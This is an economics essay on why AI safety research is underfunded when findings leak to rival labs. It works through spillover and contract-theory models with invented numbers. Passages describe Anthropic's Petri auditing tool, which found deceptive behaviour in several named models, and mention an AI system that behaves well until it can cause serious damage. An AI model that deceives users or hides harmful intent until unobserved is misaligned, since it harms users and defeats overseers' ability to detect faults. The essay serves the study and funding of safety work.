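# Knowledge spillovers and incentive contracts for privately funded safety research

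## Why safety findings that leak are hard to fund privately

AI safety research aims to keep AI models from causing harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous behavior or training that behavior out of them. Much of it happens inside labs, companies that also compete with one another in a product market. A lab bears the whole cost of its safety research, but its rivals can often use the findings for free. Economists have studied this problem in other industries since the late 1950s. An outside funder (a government, a foundation or a pool of companies) can make up some of the resulting shortfall in research funding. How much research the money buys depends on what the funder pays for, which is a question for contract theory, the branch of economics about paying people whose work the payer cannot fully observe.

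Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for catching deception and other bad behavior in AI models. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as a wealth manager's AI adviser finding instructions for the next day to push risky investments on every client. One AI model, the auditor, simulates the people and software in that situation during a long conversation with the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user. Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions on 14 models, its own and its rivals', and found worrying rates of deception in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

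Anthropic paid to build Petri, which came out of its Fellows program. Much of the work went into rewriting the auditor's instructions, because early versions asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also made it a major part of its tests for models that might sabotage AI research. Google, xAI and Moonshot received findings about their own models, and they can run Petri themselves for the price of the computing. OpenAI had received similar findings earlier in 2025, when Anthropic used an automated auditor to test OpenAI's models in a collaboration between the two companies. Chatbot users also gain if the companies fix the problems Petri finds.

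Anthropic deliberately gave Petri away, and in May 2026 it handed the tool's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Its stated reason was that others will trust the results more if no lab controls the test. Petri shows that the party that pays for research can receive little of the benefit. It doesn't prove that leakage stops research, since a lab can have its own motives for releasing a finding.

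### What leaks, and who can charge for it

A knowledge spillover is the part of a lab's findings that rivals can use without paying for it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), discoveries that other firms pick up for free raise society's return on the research without changing the discovering firm's return. The spillover share, β, is the fraction of one lab's research, from 0 to 1, that is as useful to a rival as if the rival had done it. β is probably close to 1 for a testing tool that anyone can download, and it is close to 0 for a fix to a fault in one lab's private training code.

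Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded from using it, as with street lighting. Every research finding has the first property, but findings vary in the second because a lab can keep some results secret or patent them. Findings therefore also vary in appropriability, which is how much of a finding's value its producer collects.

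A leak can also hurt the lab it came from, because a rival with a safer product may take its customers. The rivalry loss, written d, is what a lab loses when a rival gains one unit of safety knowledge. It is negative when a lab benefits from its rival becoming safer, which can happen because customers often judge an industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American nuclear operators realized after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island that each of them could suffer for the others' mistakes.

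### Why firms underinvest

Richard Nelson made the original argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm pays for research when it expects to earn more from the results than they cost. This works fairly well when the firm knows what it is looking for and can sell it. Basic research is done to gain understanding, with no particular product in mind, and its results often turn out to be useful in a business the firm is not in. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's observation that successful projects "very often have practical value in many fields". The sponsor earns money only from the fields it works in. Nelson therefore expected basic research to come mainly from firms with a broad technological base. Du Pont, one such firm, funded Wallace Carothers's open-ended work on polymers because it believed that any breakthrough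 in a new field of chemistry would probably be useful to it, and the work led to nylon.

Three years later, Kenneth Arrow widened the case in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a free market would produce too little of it. First, research is risky, and firms that cannot shift the risk to others will avoid projects that would pay off on average. Second, the producer can charge for only part of what it finds. Third, a finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a hundred do. The efficient price for an existing finding is therefore no more than the cost of passing it on, which is too low to recover the cost of the research.

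Arrow explained why it is so hard to charge for information. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. The first buyer can copy it and resell it. Using it in a product reveals part of it, and so do employees who change jobs. Patents help only partly. Suppose tests show that a metal resists heat, and this leads another inventor to test related metals. He has used the first finding and should owe something for it, as should everyone who profits from what he discovers, but no patent office could keep track of all those debts. A lab that tried to sell a method for detecting deception would face most of these problems, starting with a customer who wants to see how it works before paying.

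Arrow's paper concludes that the shortfall in research is worse the more basic the research is, and that when a firm does keep the value of a finding to itself, too few others use it. Secrecy or stronger patents, if used to encourage more safety research, would therefore leave the findings underused. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still held this view decades later. He admitted that he had been wrong to think the law would not allow patents on basic findings, but maintained that such patents do damage, because their holders had used them to keep competing researchers out. He had also come to think it too simple to explain universities and other public institutions only as corrections for market failure.

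Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, distinguishes two kinds of AI safety research. Much of the field refines established techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and labs have plenty of commercial reason to do that. Exploratory work, such as research on systems that are safe by design, is much more like Nelson's basic research, with large upfront costs and results that anyone can use. Trout strongly suspects that exploratory work is undersupplied. This is an inference from the nature of the work, and estimating the size of any shortfall would require a separate calculation.

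Leakage can also encourage firms to fund research. Aghion credits Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal with observing that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only if it does its own research. If so, a lab whose rivals' findings leak has a reason to keep its own researchers, if only to understand those findings.

### Two gaps that people confuse

A lab undervalues safety research partly because rivals can use its findings for free. It would undervalue the research even without rivals, because people who never bought the product can suffer when it fails or when somebody misuses it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on labor markets. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud usually has no dealings with the lab whose model the fraudster used. Courts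 may make the lab pay for some of the harm, but no firm can pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" against damages beyond that point, and it has little financial reason to prevent them.

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Labs A and B compete, and A is considering a project that costs $10 million. The finding would be worth $8 million to A. The spillover share β is 0.5, so B would get half as much out of it, $4 million. The finding would also spare the public $6 million of harm for which neither lab would ever have had to pay. Everyone together would gain $18 million from the project. A compares its own 8 with the cost of 10 and drops it. (If B's improvement also drew customers away from A, the comparison would look worse still: with a rivalry loss d of $2 million per unit, the half unit that reaches B costs A another million.)

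If the two labs merged, and we ignore the rivalry loss, the merged company would weigh a benefit of 12 million against a cost of 10 million and fund the project. The merger would close the spillover gap, but the company would still reject the project if it cost 13 million, because it doesn't count the public's benefit of 6 million.

Now suppose the labs stay separate and each must pay for all the harm its own models do. If the finding would prevent $4 million of harm from A's models and $2 million from B's, A counts $12 million in benefits and goes ahead with the research. Liability has closed the public-harm gap but widened the spillover gap. B now gets $6 million of value for free instead of $4 million, because the finding also reduces the damages B has to pay.

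A contract designer who confuses the two gaps will pay for the wrong thing. A pool of labs spending its own money has a reason to close only the spillover gap. A government has reason to close both, but if it paid lab A solely according to how much lab B used the finding, it would pay nothing for the reduction in harm from A's own models.

### Two contracts

A funder's money passes through two contracts before it affects any research, one in which the funder pays the lab and one in which the lab pays its researchers. The funder usually wants findings to spread, but a lab with a positive rivalry loss would rather they did not, and the lab sets the researchers' bonuses. If those bonuses reward only improvements to the lab's own model, a researcher has little reason to spend a month making a tool usable by outsiders, whatever the funder has promised the lab.

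In *Incentives in Basic Research* (1997), a funding agency's award rules act as incentives because researchers respond to whether the agency rewards past effort and whether it makes a few large awards or many small ones. A firm faces the same choices when it pays its own staff.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, assume that scientists value the freedom to choose how they work, as well as money, and ask for higher wages to give it up. A scheme that ties researchers closely to a funder's targets therefore costs the funder higher wages as well as bonuses. Aghion and colleagues add that leaky findings are a reason to subsidize research, but a much weaker reason to choose a university over a company, or the reverse. A funder can consistently accept all of Nelson's and Arrow's arguments and still give the money to a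 company lab.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Both contracts suffer from moral hazard, the problem that the payer cannot see how much effort the paid party makes. Arrow's example is fire insurance, which makes owners careless about fire. The problem is acute in research because a project that finds nothing may have had bad luck or idle staff, and an outsider cannot tell which. Arrow thought that insurance against failed research would greatly weaken the incentive to succeed.

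The natural response is to pay for results, which requires a contractible measure, meaning a result that a third party can verify. A model's safety is not such a measure, but payment could depend on whether a detector flags nine in ten deceptive transcripts from a sealed test set. The lab will then work on the kind of deception in the test set and perhaps neglect other kinds.

Paying for results also makes the party that does the work bear the risk of bad luck. Most people are risk averse and would take a sure million over an even chance of two million or nothing. Small companies often behave the same way, so they will want extra pay for bearing the risk or will decline the work. Charles Hitch, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how the American military had tried both extremes. Before the Second World War, aircraft makers built prototypes with their own money, the winner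 of a flying contest got the production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. Later, a new aircraft or missile could cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, and no company could carry that risk. The Air Force therefore paid the costs plus a fee, but once it had picked a company, that company no longer faced competition. Arrow suggested a middle course in which part of the payment depends on success. He also noted that a contractor who hopes for the next contract has some reason to do well on the current one.

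With two or more labs, a funder can use one lab's result to judge another's. Relative performance pay rises with one's own result and falls with a rival's or colleague's. This cancels common shocks, meaning luck that moves all labs' measured results together. For example, if both labs do well because the problem was easier than expected, neither earns much for it. The drawback for safety research is that a lab reduces its own pay by helping a rival.

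Joint performance pay rises with both a lab's own results and the other lab's. It gives each lab a reason to share, but pay still depends on luck that affects both labs, and each is tempted to let the other do the work. A spillover-contingent payment directly rewards the originating lab according to how much others use its findings. It works only if someone can settle attribution, which means deciding which lab or researcher produced a result or a share of it.

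### The order of decisions

A designer who starts by choosing between these kinds of pay has started too late, because the choice depends on facts that have to come first. A workable order is this:

1. Estimate how much research is missing, and keep the part due to spillovers apart from the part due to public harm.
2. Find out whether customers, insurers or the lab's own reputation already pay for some of it. Money for work that a lab would have done anyway buys nothing.
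3. List what a third party could verify about the research and its use by others, and how reliably anyone could trace a result to its source.
4. Work out how the lab will pass the payment on to its researchers, given that it may prefer less leakage than the funder does.
5. Choose what the payment depends on: a lab's result set against its rival's, both results together, use by rivals, or a prize for reaching a stated goal.
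6. Settle who puts up the money. Rivals who pool their own funds will want different terms from a government that also answers for harm to the public.

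## Working out how much research will be missing

To estimate the missing research, a funder compares how much labs will do without outside money with how much would be best for everyone. A rough estimate requires four quantities: the spillover share β, the rivalry loss d, the value of a finding to the lab that holds it, and its value to society. The example below uses invented values and only two labs. It shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the estimate, but some of its assumptions fail in real industries.

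### The two-lab example

Labs A and B each choose how much safety research to do. Doing x units costs x²/2 million dollars, so 4 units cost $8 million and 8 units cost $32 million. A lab starts with its cheapest projects, and once it has done x units, the next one costs roughly x million dollars.

Half of each lab's research also works for the other lab (β = 0.5). If lab A does x_A units of research and lab B does x_B, A ends up with x_A + βx_B units of knowledge and B with x_B + βx_A. One unit of knowledge is worth a = 10 to the lab that holds it and costs the other lab d = 4, mostly in lost customers. Society gains w = 12 from a unit held by either lab. This includes the labs' combined net gain of 10 − 4 = 6, and the other 6 goes to customers and the public.

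Lab A's profit from research is then

a(x_A + βx_B) − d(x_B + βx_A) − x_A²/2

An extra unit of research earns A the amount a. It also hands B β units of knowledge, which costs A βd. A keeps going until the next unit costs more than it brings in, which happens at

x = a − βd = 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8

B does the same sum and also stops at 8.

Now suppose the labs choose their research to maximize their joint profit, while still competing for customers. Each unit of research creates 1 + β units of knowledge across the two labs, and together they earn a − d from each unit of knowledge. Each lab then does (1 + β)(a − d) = 1.5 × 6 = 9 units of research. If the labs counted everyone's gains, each would do (1 + β)w = 1.5 × 12 = 18 units.

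Ten units per lab are therefore missing, and cooperation between the labs would supply only one of them. When A decides alone, it ignores both the half unit of knowledge that B gets for free, worth 5 to B, and the 4 that B loses because A has become safer, a net gain to B of only 1. The other nine units are missing because neither lab earns anything from what customers and the public gain. Cooperation raises each lab's profit only from 40 to 40.5. A funder who sees rivals cooperating on safety should still expect most of the shortfall to remain.

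In this example, the missing research costs society $100 million, after subtracting what the research would have cost. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so the first units a funder restores are worth the most. Raising each lab from 8 units to 13 would close half the shortfall and recover $75 million.

The answer changes a good deal with the spillover share:

| Spillover share β | Each lab on its own | Labs maximizing joint profit | Best for society | Missing per lab | Knowledge each lab holds when on its own |
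|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 12 |

If no knowledge leaks between the labs, cooperation cuts research from 10 units to 6, because part of what A earns from becoming safer is business taken from B, and labs that share their profits have no reason to pay for that. If all of it leaks, cooperation doubles research. Cooperation raises research only if B's free gain from A's research, βa, is greater than B's loss, d. This means β must be greater than d/a, which is 0.4 here.

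When d is negative, leakage increases the amount of research a lab does instead of reducing it. With d = −3 and β = 0.5, lab A does 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5 units, compared with 10 if nothing leaked. A lab in this position has good reason to give its findings away. American nuclear operators were in this position after Three Mile Island.

The shortfall remains, though. Each lab now gains when the other becomes safer, and w has to include that gain. If customers and the public still get 6 from each unit of knowledge, w rises to 13 + 6 = 19 and the best amount of research rises to 28.5 units. The shortfall is then 17 units, up from 10. Whether leakage discourages research is therefore a separate question from whether too little gets done.

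### Deriving the rivalry loss from competition

The example assumes values for a and d. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) derives the equivalent quantities from competition between two firms whose research lowers their production costs. Most later work on the subject starts from this model, in which the firms first choose how much research to do and then, knowing each other's costs, choose how much to produce.

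Customers pay a price of M − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, so the price falls as they produce more. Making one unit of the product costs firm i the amount c − x_i − βx_j. Its own research x_i lowers that cost in full, and its rival's research x_j lowers it by the fraction β. The research itself costs γx_i²/2, where γ is a constant that measures how expensive research is. (The original paper uses other letters for M and c.)

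The way to solve such a model is to start from the last stage. Once the firms have done their research, each chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Firm i's output is then

q_i = [(M − c) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The last term is the effect of the rival's research on firm i's sales. If β is below one half, the term is negative and firm i sells less, because the rival's costs have fallen further than firm i's. If β is above one half, firm i sells more.

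In the first stage the firms look ahead to these outputs and choose their research. If each looks after its own profit, it does

x* = (M − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose research to maximize their joint profit but go on competing in the product market, each does

x̂ = (M − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas are the same except that the second has 1 + β where the first has 2 − β. Cooperation therefore raises research when 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, which is true when β is above one half.

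This is the rule from the two-lab example in another form. In the output formula, a one-dollar cut in a firm's own unit cost raises its output twice as much as a one-dollar cut in its rival's unit cost lowers it. The ratio d/a is therefore one half, and so is the threshold. Rivalry is slightly weaker in the two-lab example, where d/a is 0.4, so the threshold is lower.

For example, suppose M = 160, c = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. With no leakage, each firm does 7.5 units of research alone and 3.5 in cooperation. With full leakage, each does 3.75 alone and 8.6 in cooperation, while the best amount would be 30. If the firms merged completely, they would do 10 units each, more than in cooperation, because a monopolist keeps more of what its research earns. But customers would get only 40 units of the product, compared with 45 from independent firms and 51 from firms that cooperate on research alone.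 Judging these arrangements by research spending would therefore favor the merger, even though it serves customers worst.

The 1988 paper makes a mistake about low leakage. It ranks full collusion second to the social optimum for research when β is 0.4 or less. In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed an inequality and ranked firms acting independently second instead. A merger produces more research than independence only if β is above about 0.41.

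When applied to safety research, the model leaves out the public-harm gap because its social optimum counts only the gains of customers and producers. It also treats research as lowering the cost of each sale. This fits safety work that reduces a lab's spending on refunds or repairs, but fits less well where the benefit is a better reputation.

The threshold of one half also depends on how the firms compete. *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (Leahy and Neary, 1997) extended the model to many firms and to firms that set prices instead of quantities. When firms set quantities and little research leaks, a firm that lowers its costs can push its rival to produce less, which gives it another reason to do research. When firms set prices, the rival usually responds by cutting its own price, which makes research less attractive at every level of leakage. A designer who doesn't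 know which kind of competition the labs are in should estimate d/a directly instead of relying on the one-half threshold.

### Less research can mean more knowledge

In the last column of the table for the two labs, where leakage is full, each lab does 6 units of research instead of the 10 it would do without leakage, but it ends up with 12 units of knowledge instead of 10. Together, the labs spend $36 million on research instead of $100 million.

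Michael Spence drew attention to this effect in 1984, in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*. Leakage weakens each firm's incentive to do research, but it also lowers what the industry must spend to reach a given level of knowledge. If n firms each need z units of knowledge, they must together do nz / [1 + β(n − 1)] units of research. Two labs that each need 12 units must together do 24 units of research if nothing leaks and 12 if everything does. Likewise, with the invented numbers for d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm does half as much research with full leakage as with none, but its unit cost falls by the same amount in both cases, and the research bill is a quarter of the size.

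In the two-lab example, society's total gain after research costs rises from $140 million with no leakage to $252 million with full leakage. The missing research also grows, from 2 units per lab to 18, because more research is worth doing when both labs can use it. Helping labs keep their findings secret would shrink this shortfall but leave society worse off, as Arrow's argument about underused findings suggested. It makes more sense for a funder to keep the leakage and pay for the research, and a later section works out such payments.

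The saving is only this large if the two labs find different things. With full leakage in the example, each lab spends $18 million to do 6 units of research and gains the other's 6, so each ends up with 12 units of knowledge. A single lab spending the whole $36 million would manage only about 8.5 units, because each further unit costs more. The total of 12 is believable if the labs work on different problems, but much less so if both are building the same test for deception.

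Rabah Amir objected to this feature of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000), which compares their model with one by Kamien, Muller and Zang in which a rival's spending leaks instead of its results. In the second model, full leakage gives each lab the 8.5 units it would hold if it had spent the whole $36 million itself. Amir found that the two models conflict on key conclusions and on policy, and argued that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's is doubtful when β is large. The same objection applies to the bottom row of the table. Before relying on a high β, a funder should check how far the labs' projects overlap, and lower β if they do.

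### When a lab must do research to learn

In all these models, firms can use a rival's findings without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) dropped that assumption in *Innovation and Learning* and showed that leakage can increase an industry's research when firms need their own researchers to use what others, including universities, have found. They called a firm's ability to take in outside knowledge its absorptive capacity.

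The two-lab example can include this with one change. Suppose A can use a share x_A/26 of B's research, so that it learns nothing from B if it does no research and can use half of B's findings if it does 13 units. The same holds for B. Both labs then settle at 13 units. A's last unit brings it 10 directly. It also makes another half unit of B's work usable, worth 5, and gives B half a unit more knowledge, which reduces A's gain by 2. The total, 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, equals the cost of that unit, so A has no reason to do more or less.

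An outsider would still measure a spillover share β of 0.5, but each lab now does 13 units of research, compared with 8 when it can use the other's findings without doing research of its own and 10 when nothing leaks. A funder who put the correct β into the simpler formula would badly underestimate how much the labs will do unpaid. The best amount for society rises to 26 units per lab, the point at which each can use everything the other finds, so 13 units per lab are still missing.

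Cooperation now reduces research as well, from 13 units to about 11. An extra unit of research by A gives B half a unit of knowledge, worth 5. It also adds 1.5 units to A's own knowledge, including what it lets A learn from B, and this costs B 6. Leahy and Neary (2007) proved the general result in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*. When absorbing findings takes effort, a firm's own research helps it more and its rivals' research helps it relatively less, which weakens the case for encouraging joint research. If findings are hard enough to absorb, cooperation can leave society worse off even when the partners share all their information.

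In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) described a test covering 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms. They measured each unit's research spending as a percentage of its sales from 1975 to 1977. To measure leakage, they used a survey in which research managers rated six ways of protecting an innovation, such as patents, secrecy and being first to market. They used the rating of the top method in each industry to measure how well firms there could keep the benefits of their research, so a low rating meant high leakage.

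Cohen and Levinthal found evidence that leakage does not simply discourage research. The link between better protection from leakage and more research was weaker in industries that depend more on basic science than on applied science. They had predicted this because basic findings are less tailored to a firm's needs and take more expertise to use. Four broad industries had enough data for separate estimates, and in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, research rose with leakage after they allowed for differences in demand and scientific opportunity. When they used a method that also counts business units with no research, the estimates were in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

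This is fairly good evidence that leakage does not always reduce research, but only moderate evidence for the reason. Nobody measured how hard it was to learn in each industry, so the division into basic and applied science stands in for it. The leakage measure uses managers' opinions of patents and secrecy, not records of what reached competitors. Cohen and Levinthal said that the results for the two industries were not a direct test of their model. Those results also do not show that the firms did enough research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that the increase is relative to a world without leakage, and that a gap can remain between what firms do and what would be best.

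In the same data, protection mattered more in concentrated industries, where a few firms hold most of the market and each one's progress hurts the others more. This suggests that leakage harms incentives most in those industries. Lacetera and Zirulia (2011), in *Individual Preferences, Organization, and Competition in a Model of R&D Incentive Provision*, reach a similar result in theory, with leakage strengthening research incentives where competition is weak and reducing them where it is strong. A handful of AI labs selling similar models to the same customers looks more like the case where leakage reduces incentives.

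Leakage can reduce research even when firms must do research to learn. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, added absorptive capacity to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, assuming that each extra unit of research improves a firm's ability to learn by less than the one before. A firm that learns easily makes its rival less willing to do research, because more of that research would help a competitor. Grünfeld found that absorptive capacity raises research only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak, and lowers it otherwise. In the two-lab example, if a very small research team were enough to understand everything the other lab published, leakage would be nearly complete and each lab would do about 6 units of research.

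The kind of finding therefore matters as much as the amount that leaks. A testing tool that works straight after download, as Petri largely does, gives a rival little reason to build up its own research staff. A theoretical result about how deception arises in training may be useless to a lab without people who have worked on the problem. The simple formula a − βd is a better fit for the tool, and the version with absorptive capacity for the theoretical result.

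Outside research can also encourage labs to do their own. Cohen and Levinthal found that firms spent more on research in industries where managers rated basic sciences as more relevant, while the relevance of applied sciences had no such effect. Leahy and Neary's 2007 model implies that leakage discourages research less when more knowledge comes from outside the industry, because each firm needs its own researchers to use that knowledge. Funding university safety research might therefore increase labs' own safety research instead of replacing it.

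Cohen and Levinthal also described what they called lockout, in which a firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognize which new findings matter, and so see no reason to start again. The estimates above cover a single period, so they leave this out. If a lab is about to close its only team working on a safety problem, the lost research may be much more than one year's budget would have funded.

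### What the underinvestment result needs

Subtracting what a lab does on its own from what would be best gives the missing research in the basic example:

(1 + β)w − (a − βd) = (w − a) + β(w + d)

The first part exists even without leakage. With the original numbers it is 2, and leakage adds 0.5 × 16 = 8. Of those 8 units, the lab no longer does 2 because its rival would benefit, and the other 6 become worth doing because the rival can use the research too.

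The result can fail if w is small. Suppose customers and the public gain only 1 from each unit of knowledge, so that w is 7. With no leakage, each lab still does 10 units, although 7 would be best. The labs are spending money to take customers from each other, and they do too much research until β passes about 0.27. *Identifying Technology Spillovers* allows for the possibility that real industries overinvest, contrary to the usual view, if rivalry effects outweigh spillovers. Safety research that prevents harm to the public has a higher w, which makes overinvestment less likely. A funder should be more suspicious of work that mainly makes one lab look safer than another.

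The claim that leakage lowers research requires two more conditions than the claim that too little research gets done. A lab must lose when its rival becomes safer, and it must be able to use its rival's findings without doing much research of its own. The first condition fails when d = −3, and the second probably failed in chemicals and electrical equipment.

The formula also treats β as fixed. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted that it can change with how basic the research is, how standardized the product is, and what agreement the firms have with each other. A lab can influence all of these to some extent. Grünfeld cites work by Kamien and Zang in which firms may choose a line of research because little of it will help a competitor. A lab that did this could keep a respectable safety budget while avoiding general tools and basic questions. The missing research would then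 not show up in spending figures, so a funder would have to look at what kind of work the lab had dropped.

With more than two labs, the shortfall is usually larger. If a third lab joined the example and a lab still lost 4 from each rival's gain, every lab would do 10 − 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 units on its own, while the best amount would rise to 24.

A funder will never know the four quantities exactly, and some errors matter more than others. If we change the original numbers one at a time, an error of 1 in w moves the estimate of missing research by 1.5 units per lab, compared with 1 unit for a and 0.5 units for d. An error of 0.1 in β moves it by 1.6 units. The rivalry loss determines whether cooperation would help, but a funder estimating the size of the shortfall learns more from better estimates of the value to society and the spillover share.

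## Checking whether the market already pays for safety

Each lab in the two-lab example does 8 units of safety research without outside funding, because the research brings it some return. How much real labs would do without outside funding depends largely on who notices when a model fails and whether they can penalize the lab. A business notices within days if its chatbot insults customers, but catastrophic loss of control over AI has no track record on which customers could compare labs. Economic models of these two situations lead to very different conclusions.

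### Failures that customers notice

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a provider that rents out a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider first does safety training that improves every agency's chatbot, and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much further to train its chatbot on its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

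The agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's cost per sale, so the agency expands and takes business from the others. Suppose there are five agencies whose services score 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that for every $7 an agency gains from a safer chatbot, the other four lose $4 between them. The agency decides how much to invest based on its own $7 gain, although the industry as a whole gains only $3.

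The agencies may still invest too little for society, because customers also benefit from lower prices. Counting that benefit raises the total gain to $7.50, slightly more than the agency's own gain. If the services score 0.6 instead, competition is stronger and the agencies invest slightly too much. These comparisons exclude any harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for.

The provider's position is worse. Its training helps every agency, but it earns money from that only through fees, and each agency keeps part of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half, charges a flat subscription, and must collect four times as much data to be twice as useful, because general data fits no agency perfectly. If the agencies are also doing training of their own, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by paying for more,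 but each bargains alone. (The provider can also invest too much, if the agencies have stopped training and compete so hard that safety is worth far more to each of them than to the industry.)

An AI lab that sells to businesses is in the provider's position. For everyday faults, then, the market pays the lab's customers to fix their own chatbots but pays the lab for only part of the general work. Tsoy assumes that accidents become predictably rarer as training data grows, and leaves out catastrophes.

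### Failures that are rare or hard to trace

The market can encourage safety through lost customers, bad publicity and court damages, but only if somebody observes a failure and connects it to the lab. Bengio and colleagues say companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, someone whose face appears in a sexual image made without consent may never learn which tool made it. Rare failures also weaken the incentive. If a shortcut in testing leads to disaster once in fifty years, a lab that takes it will probably look just as safe as its rivals for a decade.

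Liability can help, depending on its design. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, nobody's safety investment changes, because the provider passes the cost on in higher fees. New liability encourages safety investment by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the business less profitable. The second effect dominates if more training does little to reduce the added cost.

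Making a lab pay for all the harm it does can also go too far, because the lab doesn't collect all the benefits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a single firm would release a risky AI system at the right time when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. With two firms, even this rule can fail, because each may release early to win customers first.

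Damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a lab is able to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter even this kind of risk, because smaller accidents and the catastrophe would come from the same underlying failure. That is plausible for a fault that causes small accidents first, but much less plausible for an AI system that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage, since nobody would have sued over it beforehand.

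Competition can also make labs too cautious. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm learns from its own tests and from watching what happens when a rival releases a similar system. If tests are poor and the two systems are very alike, each firm may wait for the other to release first. Learning from a rival's release is also a knowledge spillover, and a funder could mistake the resulting delay for a commitment to safety, even though the firm may be spending very little on research while it waits.

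### When a catastrophe would hit every lab

Because labs share the risk of a catastrophe, each has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe, which lowers the rivalry loss d and could make it negative. But labs also compete to be first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each incentive matters.

The model has three labs and covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research, meaning work on stronger models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. The first lab to finish has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a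 catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

In the main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of what labs will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 69 months follow from these assumptions. The model can therefore show what would explain a race this fast, but not that labs are racing.

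The labs go faster than the common rule would allow because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only the third of the added hazard that it bears itself, not the two thirds that fall on the other two labs. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by about 0.083, where 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest, 0.005 from ignoring the hazard to the other labs, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. Under the common rule, only impatience would count, so a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

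The contest looks less dominant in terms of the risk itself, and how much less depends on the order of the calculation:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if the shared hazard goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

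The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the hazard. If the risk when racing is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, so a funder who believes those surveys should not use the split.

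Leaks of capability findings affect this race very differently from leaks of safety findings. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would advance together and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each would take the whole hazard into account. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish late, withhold some findings, and have foreign rivals who read what they release.

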